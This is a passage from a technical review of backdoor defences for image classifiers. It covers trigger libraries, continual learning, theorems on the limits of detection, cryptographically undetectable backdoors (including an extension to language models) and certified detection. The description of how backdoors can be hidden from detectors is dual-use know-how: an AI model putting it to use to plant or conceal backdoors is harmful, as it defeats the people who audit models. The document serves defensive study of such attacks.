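A reconstruction that activates the backdoor may also look different from the attacker's trigger, as Neural Cleanse's reconstructions of the Trojan triggers did. If a defender trained DBOM on such a reconstruction, DBOM would learn a pattern that none of the poisoned images contain.

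The two sources work better together. Inversion gives a candidate target label and a rough pattern, which the defender can look for among flagged images with that label. If the pattern is there, the defender can copy the real trigger from those images. For example, ten photographs might be enough to recover a green triangle, which the defender could then stamp onto thousands of clean signs, so the detector would no longer have to learn from a few examples.

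A defender can reproduce patches, logos and fixed overlays. To reproduce a warp, they would have to estimate the displacement of each pixel. For sunglasses or a bandana, they could take new photographs. For an input-dependent pattern, they would need the network that computes it, which only the attacker has. Few-example learning is therefore most useful for triggers that a defender can recognise but not reproduce.

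### Grouping suspects without labels

Flagged images may contain a known trigger, a new one or none at all. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies the same situation with ordinary objects. Some images in a collection have labels, and the task is to assign each of the others to a labelled class or a new one. An older task, novel category discovery, assumes that all the unlabelled images belong to new classes. That assumption would not suit a defender, because some flagged images are false alarms. In the generalised version, "clean" can be one of the labelled classes, so false alarms can be assigned to it.

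Vaze and colleagues first train an image network with a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image, as well as those of different images with the same label. They then group the features with a modified k-means that keeps labelled images in the cluster for their class but lets unlabelled images join any cluster.

The second stage needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. To estimate it, Vaze and colleagues cluster all the images with different values of k and keep the value whose clusters best match the known labels. This gave 9 classes instead of 10 on CIFAR-10 and exactly 100 on CIFAR-100, but 231 instead of 200 on a set of bird species and 520 instead of 683 on a set of plants.

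On CIFAR-10, with five labelled classes and five new ones, the method correctly grouped 97.9% of the unlabelled images from the labelled classes and 88.2% of those from the new classes. It was less accurate on similar-looking classes, scoring 56.6% and 48.7% on bird species, with about 30 images of each new species, and 57.6% and 29.9% on car models.

Triggers are likely to be closer to the hard cases. Two yield signs with different small patches look more alike than a yield sign and a stop sign with the same patch, so the network could cluster images by sign instead of by trigger. The first training stage could make this worse. The altered copies are often crops, and one crop may include a corner patch that the other lacks. Training the network to represent both crops similarly then teaches it to ignore the patch. Training on the labelled triggers should counteract this, because it teaches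 the network to group yield signs and stop signs that carry the same square. No experiment has measured whether this would help the network group images by a trigger it has not seen.

*Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) describes the usual setting as a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. A defender, by contrast, can make as many labelled images as they like by stamping recorded triggers onto clean photographs, but may have only a few dozen unlabelled suspect images.

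The result depends on what counts as one trigger. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) points out that research on category discovery has not defined "category". Vaze and colleagues accept that the labels determine how finely a method divides the images, since the same photographs of cars could be labelled by manufacturer, model or variant. DBOM's library lists two squares from different attacks as separate triggers, so a method that learned from it might split large and small green triangles into two types. This would do little harm if the defender only wants to remove poisoned images, but it would leave fewer examples for each new label.

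### A similar system for image generators

*Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026) describes a system that carries out most of these steps for a different problem, identifying which image generator produced a synthetic face. It is evidence only by analogy, because a generator leaves traces across the whole image, while a trigger may change only a few pixels.

The system trains on faces from ten known generators and then receives faces from ten others. It rejects an image as unfamiliar if its energy is above a threshold. With the settings they used, the energy is

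E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(lₖ(x))

where lₖ(x) is the classifier's raw score for generator k. Unlike the softmax probabilities that DBOM uses, the energy changes when all the scores fall together. In the invented examples from the section on DBOM, the recognised yield sign had top scores of 24, 22, 21 and 20, which give an energy of −24.2. The warped sign, with 12, 9 and 8, has an energy of −12.1, so this rule could reject it even though its top answer had the higher probability. Nobody has reported testing such a rule on DBOM.

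Infantino and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 5% of validation images from the known generators. On the test images, it rejected 47.97% of the faces from unknown generators and 5.47% of those from known ones. It assigned slightly more than half of the faces from unknown generators to a known generator.

A rejected image joins an existing group of unknown images if it is close enough to one, and otherwise goes into a buffer. When the buffer holds 700 images, a clustering program looks for new groups in it. A group becomes a new type only if it has at least 300 images and is compact enough. The system discards images that stay in the buffer for more than four rounds.

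In the main test, the system began with groups for seven of the unknown generators and discovered the other three as their images arrived. It assigned 84.50% of the images from these three to a group, and 95.82% of the assigned images were in the right one. It left most of the wrongly rejected images from known generators unassigned, so few of them ended up in the new groups.

The minimum of 300 images would exclude many attacks. At a rejection rate of 47.97%, a trigger would have to appear in about 625 images, or 1.6% of the GTSRB training set, before 300 of them reached the buffer. Infantino and colleagues lowered the minimum to 200 for a second test because that test had fewer images. A defender would not know how many poisoned images to expect, and a lower minimum would let in more accidental groups.

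Ordinary image processing also disrupted the groups. Infantino and colleagues measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common generator in their group. When they clustered all the images from the unknown generators, purity fell from 89.19% on unaltered images to 47.16% after one random change, such as compression, cropping or blur, and to 28.83% after three. Images collected from the web have often gone through several such changes.

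The choice of features strongly affected the results. A classifier trained on features from I-JEPA, a general image encoder, identified the ten known generators with 96.73% accuracy. But clustering the unknown generators using only this classifier's internal features gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.00. This index measures agreement with the true groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Descriptors of the image's fine structure reached 0.66 alone and 0.87 when combined with the classifier's features. Features that distinguish known types well may therefore be almost useless for separating new ones. For triggers, adding the high-frequency measurements of Zeng and colleagues to CLIP's embeddings might help.

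### Why an update can damage old knowledge

Training on a new trigger can reduce accuracy on the old ones, which is called forgetting. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the new examples, and nothing keeps the parameters at values that worked for the earlier examples. Studies of continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks in sequence, usually report the average final accuracy on all tasks and the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

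Training DBOM on a new trigger can affect how it handles old ones, because they share a small number of parts. Its 20 prompts serve all the trigger–object pairs. When DBOM retrieves two prompts for an image of a green triangle, training changes both prompts and their keys, and images with an old trigger may depend on the same two. The risk is greater for the prefix adapter. DBOM uses the whole adapter for every image, so any change to its weights can shift the prefix for clean signs and for all six old triggers.

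The keyed repository is known from L2P, a method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, designed to reduce forgetting. Like DBOM, L2P uses a frozen network's features to pick the prompts with the nearest keys. It places these prompts in front of the image's own tokens. Training minimises

L = L_class + λ Σ γ(q(x), kₛ)

L_class is the usual classification loss, q(x) is the frozen network's feature vector for the image, and γ is the distance from q(x) to each selected key kₛ. The sum pulls the selected keys towards the images that use them.

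When the tasks are very different, L2P also multiplies each key's distance during training by hₛ, the frequency with which earlier tasks used that key's prompt. For example, a key at distance 0.3 with a frequency of 0.5 gets a value of 0.15, while a key at distance 0.4 with a frequency of 0.1 gets 0.04. L2P picks the second key, even though it is farther away, because its prompt has been used less.

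On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, L2P learned the classes in successive groups and ended with an average accuracy of 83.83% and forgetting of 7.63 points. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same sequence gave 33.61% accuracy and 86.87 points of forgetting. Training on all the classes together gave 90.85% accuracy. In another test, Wang and colleagues used five quite different datasets as the tasks and removed parts of the method in turn.

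| Version of L2P | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.14 | 4.64 |
| No preference for little-used prompts | 62.26 | 17.84 |
| Average of each prompt as its key, instead of a learnable key | 58.33 | 20.45 |
| One prompt for all tasks | 51.96 | 26.60 |

A keyed repository alone did not prevent forgetting in this test. L2P lost nearly 19 points of accuracy without its preference for little-used prompts. DBOM's published description includes no such preference, but a defender could add one fairly easily. Applying it requires knowing when a new task begins, and the defender knows this because they decide when to add a trigger.

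A larger repository may also help. DBOM has 20 keys no matter how many triggers it covers, so new triggers have to share keys with old ones. However, *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) argues that prompts from other tasks can interfere with key matching in a shared pool, and that adding keys for each task takes more memory and computation.

A more direct remedy is to keep training on old examples. When Wang and colleagues let L2P store ten images per class, its accuracy on the five datasets rose from 81.14% to 88.95%. Continual-learning researchers often rule this out because old data may be private or too large to store. A defender with a trigger library already has the old examples and can make more, so forgetting should be easier to control here than in most of these studies.

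### Separate prompts for each new kind

Another way to protect old knowledge is to stop sharing prompts between domains. *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Huang and Hong, 2022) trains a new set of prompts for each new domain (a new kind of data with the same possible answers) and leaves the earlier sets unchanged. It also stores five typical feature vectors for each domain. When an image arrives, the method finds the nearest stored vector and uses that domain's prompts.

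They tested this on deepfake detection, where the answer is always "real" or "fake" but the kind of fake changes. The table gives the CLIP version's accuracy (%) on five kinds of deepfake as it learned them one after another.

| Most recent kind learned | GauGAN | BigGAN | WildDeepfake | WhichFaceReal | SAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauGAN | 99.85 | 87.75 | 49.15 | 50.50 | 50.00 |
| BigGAN | 99.90 | 98.88 | 51.24 | 52.50 | 50.00 |
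| WildDeepfake | 99.90 | 98.75 | 82.16 | 52.25 | 51.11 |
| WhichFaceReal | 99.85 | 98.50 | 82.06 | 96.25 | 52.22 |
| SAN | 99.30 | 96.75 | 82.06 | 96.25 | 68.89 |

Later updates caused little forgetting. Accuracy on BigGAN fell by about two points over the next three updates, and the other losses were smaller. But the detector performed close to chance on three of the kinds until it was trained on them. Training on GauGAN improved accuracy on BigGAN, while training on all four other kinds barely improved accuracy on SAN. The image detectors of Stein and colleagues likewise did best on unseen triggers that were closely related to ones in the library.

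S-Prompts had an average accuracy of 88.65% at the end, compared with 61.28% for L2P. Part of this gap comes from CLIP, since L2P used an image network without a text encoder. A version of S-Prompts without text reached 74.51%, so the design accounts for at most about 13 of the 27 points. The training data contained about 27,000 images, so these results do not show how well the method learns from only a few images.

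The model's main weakness on SAN was choosing the right prompts. When Wang and colleagues told it which domain each image came from, accuracy rose from 68.89% to 85.56%. Choosing prompts may be harder for triggers, because the kinds of deepfake differ in subject matter as well as in how they were made, but the same yield sign can carry any trigger. CLIP's features may then be enough to recognize the yield sign but not to choose the right trigger's prompts.

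S-Prompts is better suited to detectors whose set of possible answers stays fixed. The 2024 and 2025 detectors of Stein and colleagues always answer "clean" or "backdoored", so a new trigger is just a new domain. DBOM also has to learn a new answer. Wang and colleagues did not get good results when they applied S-Prompts to tasks that add new answers, and they attribute this to choosing the wrong prompts, which does more harm in those tasks.

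### Learning from five images

More recent work uses few examples, though again of ordinary objects. *Can Synthetic Images Conquer Forgetting?* (2025) follows the standard test, in which a model learns 100 bird species from a full training set, then ten more batches of ten species with only five images per species. The researcher measures accuracy after every batch and the total drop in accuracy from the first stage to the last. A test for new triggers could use the same procedure.

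*Breaking Forgetting* (2025) adds classes without training. It represents each class by a prototype, a typical vector in CLIP's feature space, and assigns an image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. Adding a class adds one prototype and leaves the others unchanged. The new prototype can still cause errors if it is so close to an old one that some of the old class's images are assigned to the new class.

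To make up for the small number of examples, the method uses a diffusion model to generate more images of each class. This is unlikely to work for triggers, because a generated image of a faint trigger would have to reproduce the pattern almost exactly, whereas a generated bird only has to look like the right species.

Trigger prototypes would also contain a lot of object information. Suppose each embedding is the sum of an object part, which varies by about 0.5 from image to image, and a trigger part of length 0.1. Averaging five images reduces the object variation to 0.5/√5 = 0.22, which is still about twice the length of the trigger part. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 25 images. The defender could instead subtract the average embedding of clean images of the same objects, which would remove most of the object part if the two parts do add like this.

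Results on ordinary objects can also make few-example learning look easier than it is, because CLIP may have already learned the supposedly new classes. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) adds an unlearning step to the test, so that the model has to learn each class from the examples. The results of all 13 CLIP-based methods it compared differed significantly from their results on the usual test. This stricter test is closer to a defender's situation, because CLIP is unlikely to have learned the difference between l0-inv and scattered BadNets pixels from captions on the web.

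### The missing experiment

The two datasets and six triggers that Stein and colleagues used would be enough for a first test of their proposal. A researcher could train DBOM on three triggers and add the other three one at a time. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to choose and order the added triggers, and the sample tested should include cases where a new trigger closely resembles others in the library and cases where it resembles none. A later test could add triggers that warp the image and triggers that are physical objects.

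The table lists the conditions to vary.

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Examples of each new trigger | 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, with several random selections of each |
| Objects in the examples | One kind of sign, or as many kinds as possible |
| Parts that train | Repository and adapter only, or with a learnable vector for the new name |
| Old examples during the update | None, a few for each trigger, or the whole library |
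| Wrongly labelled additions | 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the examples |
| Source of the examples | Real poisoned images, or clean images stamped with a reconstructed pattern |

After each update, the researcher would measure DBOM's recall on the new trigger, how often it names that trigger correctly, and its accuracy on every older trigger. The researcher would also need to report recall separately for signs that were absent from the examples, because if DBOM recognises the green triangle only on the signs in the examples, it has learned those images rather than the trigger.

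A small increase in false alarms can outweigh the benefit of the update. GTSRB has 12,630 clean test images, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points is about 13 more false alarms. A change that small could be due to chance, so the researcher should repeat each update several times. The researcher should also keep the same alarm threshold before and after the update, because adjusting it could hide a loss of accuracy.

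Comparing the updated DBOM with the previous version and with one retrained from scratch on the enlarged library would show whether the update is worthwhile. The previous version may already flag the new trigger under an old name. If fine-tuning with a few old examples worked nearly as well as retraining, it would save most of the computing time.

The mislabelled additions should include both clean images and images with a different trigger. If four of 20 examples of the green triangle are clean yield signs, DBOM may learn to treat yield signs as suspicious. Errors can also be deliberate. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) showed that an attacker can poison a prompt-based continual learner through its training data.

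Using random errors is only a first test, because a real alarm's errors tend to resemble each other. For example, an alarm that flags snow as a trigger would add several snowy signs to the same update. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with images flagged by a real alarm and grouped by a clustering method that had no access to the true labels.

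## What theory says about detecting arbitrary triggers

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves that no single detector can catch every trigger an attacker might use on data as varied as images. Such a detector would save defenders from adding triggers one at a time. The proof covers the worst case, in which the attacker's only constraint is a minimum difference between clean and poisoned data. Detection can still work when the attack is restricted further, and other results identify restrictions that are sufficient.

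### Four defenders with growing knowledge

In the model of Pichler and colleagues, clean images follow a distribution P₀ and poisoned images follow another distribution, P_b. Each image includes its label, so an attacker who changes only labels also changes the distribution. A coin toss decides whether the N images in a training set all come from P₀ or from the mixture

P₁ = πP_b + (1 − π)P₀

where π is the share of poisoned images. The detector has to work out the result of the toss. Its error α is the average of its false-alarm rate and the rate at which it misses attacks, so guessing gives an error of ½. A universal detector must achieve this error for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b.

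| Type of detector | What the defender has |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean images |
| 1 | The training set and some clean images |
| 2 | The training set and exact knowledge of P₀ |
| 3 | The training set and exact knowledge of both P₀ and P_b |

Type 3 resembles a detector whose library already contains the attacker's trigger. Each type can do everything the previous one can, so a task impossible for type 2 is also impossible for types 0 and 1.

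No detector can succeed if P₀ and P_b are identical, so the permitted pairs must differ by some minimum amount. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images:

TV(P₀, P_b) = max over A of |P₀(A) − P_b(A)|

For example, let A be the set of images with a white square in one corner. If every poisoned image is in A but only one clean image in a thousand is, the distance is at least 0.999. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no images in common.

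Detection is easy for a defender who knows the attack. At a distance of 0.999, a type 3 detector needs only one image to tell a fully poisoned training set from a clean one, with an error of at most 0.05%.

### The bound for universal detectors

The main theorem concerns type 2 detectors, which know the clean distribution but not the attack. Let K be the number of possible images, and let the permitted pairs be all those with a distance of at least 1 − η. A detector with error α then needs a training set of size

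N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (ηK − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

For large K, the right-hand side is close to √(ηK ln(1/(2α))). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries with 256 possible values each, so K is 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the detector needs at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, and with η close to 1 it needs about 10³⁶⁹⁹. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Even for handwritten digits in pure black and white, the bound is 10¹¹⁶ images. If K is infinite, no training set is large enough, and every detector does no better than guessing against some attack.

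The bound does not depend on how many extra clean images the defender has. It also does not depend on π, so it holds even if every training image is poisoned.

The proof resembles the birthday problem, the question of how many people it takes before two are likely to share a birthday. The clean images are pure noise, drawn uniformly from K possible images. The attacker secretly picks a random list of at most ηK of these and draws all poisoned images from it. A type 3 defender has the list and can check the training set against it. To a type 2 defender, each poisoned image looks like any other noise, and the only clue is that images from the list are more likely to occur twice. With a list of a million images and a training set of 100, the chance of a repeat is only about 0.5%. It reaches 50% at about 1,200 images, close to the square root of the list's length, which is why the bound contains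 a square root.

### What the worst case leaves open

The bound disappears at η = 0, when no image can be both clean and poisoned. A type 2 detector then only has to look for an image that P₀ never produces. But any overlap restores the bound, and η would have to be below about 10⁻⁷³⁸⁹ for it to fall to 50,000 images on CIFAR-10.

The exception also requires exact knowledge of P₀. Suppose the clean images are a random half of all possible noise images and the poisoned images are the other half. The two halves do not overlap, but a defender who has only samples of clean images cannot tell which half a new image is in unless it exactly matches one of those samples.

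For practical detection, it matters more that the theorem covers every possible pair of distributions. Real photographs are not noise, and a random list of noise images is not a trigger in the usual sense because it has no shared pattern for a model to learn. Poisoning a training set with it would probably give the attacker no control over new images, but the theorem's definition of a backdoor does not require the attack to work. Detecting only working backdoors in photographs is therefore easier, although the theorem does not show how much easier.

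The theorem shows that each detector has some attack that defeats it, not that one attack defeats every detector. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, which lie around (1, 1) for label 1 and around (−1, −1) for label −1. Their example detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto one fixed direction, and checks whether the projections follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction can flip a point's label and move the point so that the projections still follow this curve. With 150 points and a poisoning rate of 50%, the attack moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test didn't detect it (p = 0.24). A test along another direction might have caught the attack, but then the attacker could have prepared for that test instead.

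Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when there are few enough possible inputs, but their guarantee is weak. With 50,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned, and η = 0.001, it ensures an error below 10% only if there are at most 13 possible inputs. They conclude that detectors for realistic data need assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that their theorem does not contradict the success of published detectors in specific settings.

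### Single inputs and out-of-distribution detection

A similar bound applies to a defender who screens inputs while a model is in use. Let r be the probability that the model and the input are both clean, or the probability that the model has a backdoor and the input carries the trigger, whichever is smaller. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, every detector has an error of at least r against some attack. For example, if 1% of cases are attacks and the rest are clean inputs to clean models, every detector has an error of at least 1% against some attack. A detector that always answers "clean" would also have an error of 1%.

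Detecting an unknown attack is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising data that do not come from a known distribution. Pichler and colleagues prove that a type 1 detector with enough clean images can do almost as well as a type 3 detector if, and only if, out-of-distribution detection is learnable for the permitted pairs. "Learnable" means that more clean samples bring the detector's average error as close as desired to the best possible, at a rate that holds for all the pairs. A defender might therefore detect a trigger without any example of it if clean images and triggers are both restricted enough. The theorem does not establish which restrictions would suffice for photographs.

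### Triggers that are natural features

A defender who scans a training set also needs a way to tell triggers from harmless patterns. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this is impossible without assumptions, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these photographs were more likely to label other images "cat" after the researchers added a hat. Photographs of cats wearing hats are plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag them.

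Some triggers work on models that were never poisoned. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the photograph as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor, including in publicly available clean models.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than a general proof. Their solution is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

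To define strength, they let g(k) be the average score that models give to the labels of images with a feature when exactly k other images with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more example. A successful backdoor must be strong at some k, because g is low without any poisoned images and high with all of them.

To estimate feature strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output on that image based on which images the model was trained on. They proved that the poisoned images are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if these formulas are accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin. Solving the problem exactly would take too long, so they ran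 many approximate searches and scored each image by how often it appeared in the results.

These scores had an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.955 across eight attacks. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger to at least 83%, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, ISPL, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks but reached only 71% on one.

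The method removes a fixed share of the images whether or not any are poisoned, so a defender cannot use it to determine whether an attack took place. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the images it removed were clean.

The central assumption also failed in one setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the training set contained enough poison for the backdoor to work fully, so one more poisoned image had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers tested the assumption with the true list of poisoned images, the AUROC was only 0.609. Training the models on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised it to 0.993. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate would have to try several subset sizes.

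### Backdoors that the trainer hides

An attacker who trains the model has more freedom than one who only supplies images. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key for altering any application slightly so that the model approves it. The researchers prove that the company can hide such a backdoor, in two senses.

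The first guarantee covers defenders with black-box access, who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, any model can be given a backdoor such that these defenders cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The second guarantee is that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the defender also has all the weights and the training data (white-box access). "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than the first, since a white-box defender can also run every black-box test.

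The white-box proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It covers only two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features (fixed random transformations of the input) and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the detector a natural standard for a clean model. A later extension covers arbitrary neural networks and language models, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical method of hiding how a program works. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a substantial gap between the 2022 proof and modern deep networks, and it only conjectures that its own backdoors are undetectable.

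Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance (TV), even when the defender has all the weights. The best possible test has an error of ½ − ½TV, so even a defender with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs with unusually similar outputs, but this is not the same as having a pattern that forces a chosen label.

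With the black-box construction, a defender who collected examples of a new trigger would also be unable to stamp it onto clean images. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who can request triggered versions of any inputs they choose cannot make a new triggered input without the key.

None of these proofs covers an attacker who can only add poisoned images to someone else's training set. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning is probably detectable in the white-box sense, given the success of spectral signatures.

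A client can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company followed the agreed algorithm, although producing the proof takes much more work than training honestly. Further training is unreliable because signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding noise to each input can help, but only if the client knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs.

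### When a suspect input makes defence possible

A defender who has the suspect input as well as the model is in a better position. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this case as a game over a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
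2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but it can differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random choice in the second step is essential. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that outputs 1 on one input and an unrelated input to check, and could only guess.

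With a random trigger, the best possible success rate is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. Defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defence in the proof takes a small random sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspect input. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer. The samples must be small so that most of them contain no input on which f* differs from f. The proof gives a success rate of about 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% for d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶. At ε = 10⁻⁴ with the same d, the formula no longer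 guarantees better results than guessing.

The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so this result guarantees a defense for large networks only against very rare triggers. It also assumes that the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately chooses one, such as a yellow square.

The defence takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study efficient ones. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) both exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Under those assumptions, an attacker can hide the altered answer inside the program, even from a defender who has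 the program and the trigger.

Backdoors are easier to detect in decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect a trigger just by counting the questions on the way to the leaf, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path and a random input rarely follows one. For example, in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf after 30 or more questions. The defender here examines how the function computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other classes of function.

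They also describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan on a method that skips detection. The method computes a corrected answer for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, whether or not there is a backdoor.

### A guarantee for faint, robust triggers

A defender can also guarantee detection in ordinary image classifiers if the attack is restricted. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a certified backdoor detector that inspects a trained model and is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the trigger meets a stated condition. The defender needs a small set of clean images, but not the training data or an example of the trigger.

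CBD takes one image from each class, makes many copies of each with random noise added, and records how often the model gives each label. It averages each label's frequency over the images and keeps the largest average, which Xiang and colleagues call the local dominant probability. If a clean model has four classes and nearly always labels the noisy copies correctly, all four averages are about 0.25. If a backdoor makes the model label 60% of the noisy copies from the other three classes as class 4, the average for class 4 rises to (3 × 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.7.

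To set a threshold, the defender trains up to 100 clean models on the small image set and computes the same statistic for each. CBD raises an alarm if the suspect model's value is high compared with theirs. Xiang and colleagues prove that it will detect a backdoor if

Δ < σ [Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)]

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the sampled images (measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes), σ is the strength of the noise, s is the threshold, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The trigger's robustness, ρ, is the lowest probability that a triggered image still gets the target label after the noise is added. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a trigger with ρ = 0.9 is certain to be caught if Δ is below 1.28. At ρ = 0.7, the limit falls to 0.52. The guarantee therefore covers faint triggers that withstand noise, however the attacker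 made them.

The researchers first tested random patterns with Δ of at most 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a pattern can change every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 levels out of 255. They trained 50 backdoored models on each dataset. With the best settings, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoors on GTSRB and 84% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CBD detected every backdoor on both datasets with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoors and CBD detected 98%, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. On TinyImageNet, the guarantee covered 40% and CBD detected 72%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

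The guarantee covered fewer of the more familiar triggers. An optional setting in CBD lowers the threshold by ignoring the highest 20% of the clean models' values as outliers. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected, with the percentage covered by the guarantee in brackets.

| Dataset | Trigger | No values ignored | Highest 20% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets square | 75 (5) | 90 (15) |
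| GTSRB | Chessboard pattern | 95 (80) | 95 (85) |
| GTSRB | Blended pattern | 80 (20) | 95 (35) |
| SVHN | BadNets square | 75 (45) | 95 (65) |
| SVHN | Chessboard pattern | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| SVHN | Blended pattern | 80 (75) | 90 (80) |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets square | 50 (5) | 75 (25) |
| CIFAR-10 | Chessboard pattern | 100 (90) | 100 (100) |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended pattern | 45 (30) | 60 (40) |

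CBD raised no false alarms on GTSRB or SVHN, with or without the optional setting. On CIFAR-10, the setting increased the false-alarm rate from zero to 25%. This is close to the theoretical limit of 24% for a large number of clean models. That limit assumes that the defender's clean models tend to have higher values than the clean models under inspection.

A defender cannot check whether an unknown trigger meets the condition, because Δ and ρ depend on the trigger. But if CBD raises no alarm, the defender can rule out every trigger that meets the condition. Large or fragile triggers remain possible. Xiang and colleagues also exclude attacks with several triggers or target labels.

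CBD only uses the model's outputs, so it cannot detect the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. The two results are consistent because those triggers cannot be both faint and robust, as CBD requires. If they were, adding noise to clean images would sometimes activate the backdoor, and a defender could find inputs on which the backdoored and clean models differ.

CBD also fails to detect WaNet's warps, but Xiang and colleagues found a simple defence against them, which is to add noise to each input many times and take the most common label. On GTSRB and SVHN, this quickly reduced the attack's success with little loss of accuracy on clean images. They suggest that certified detection and certified training may together cover all attacks in future, with detection catching the stronger backdoors and training disabling the weaker ones. Triggers such as sunglasses are difficult for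 this plan, because they change too much of the image for CBD's guarantee to apply and a little noise is unlikely to hide them.
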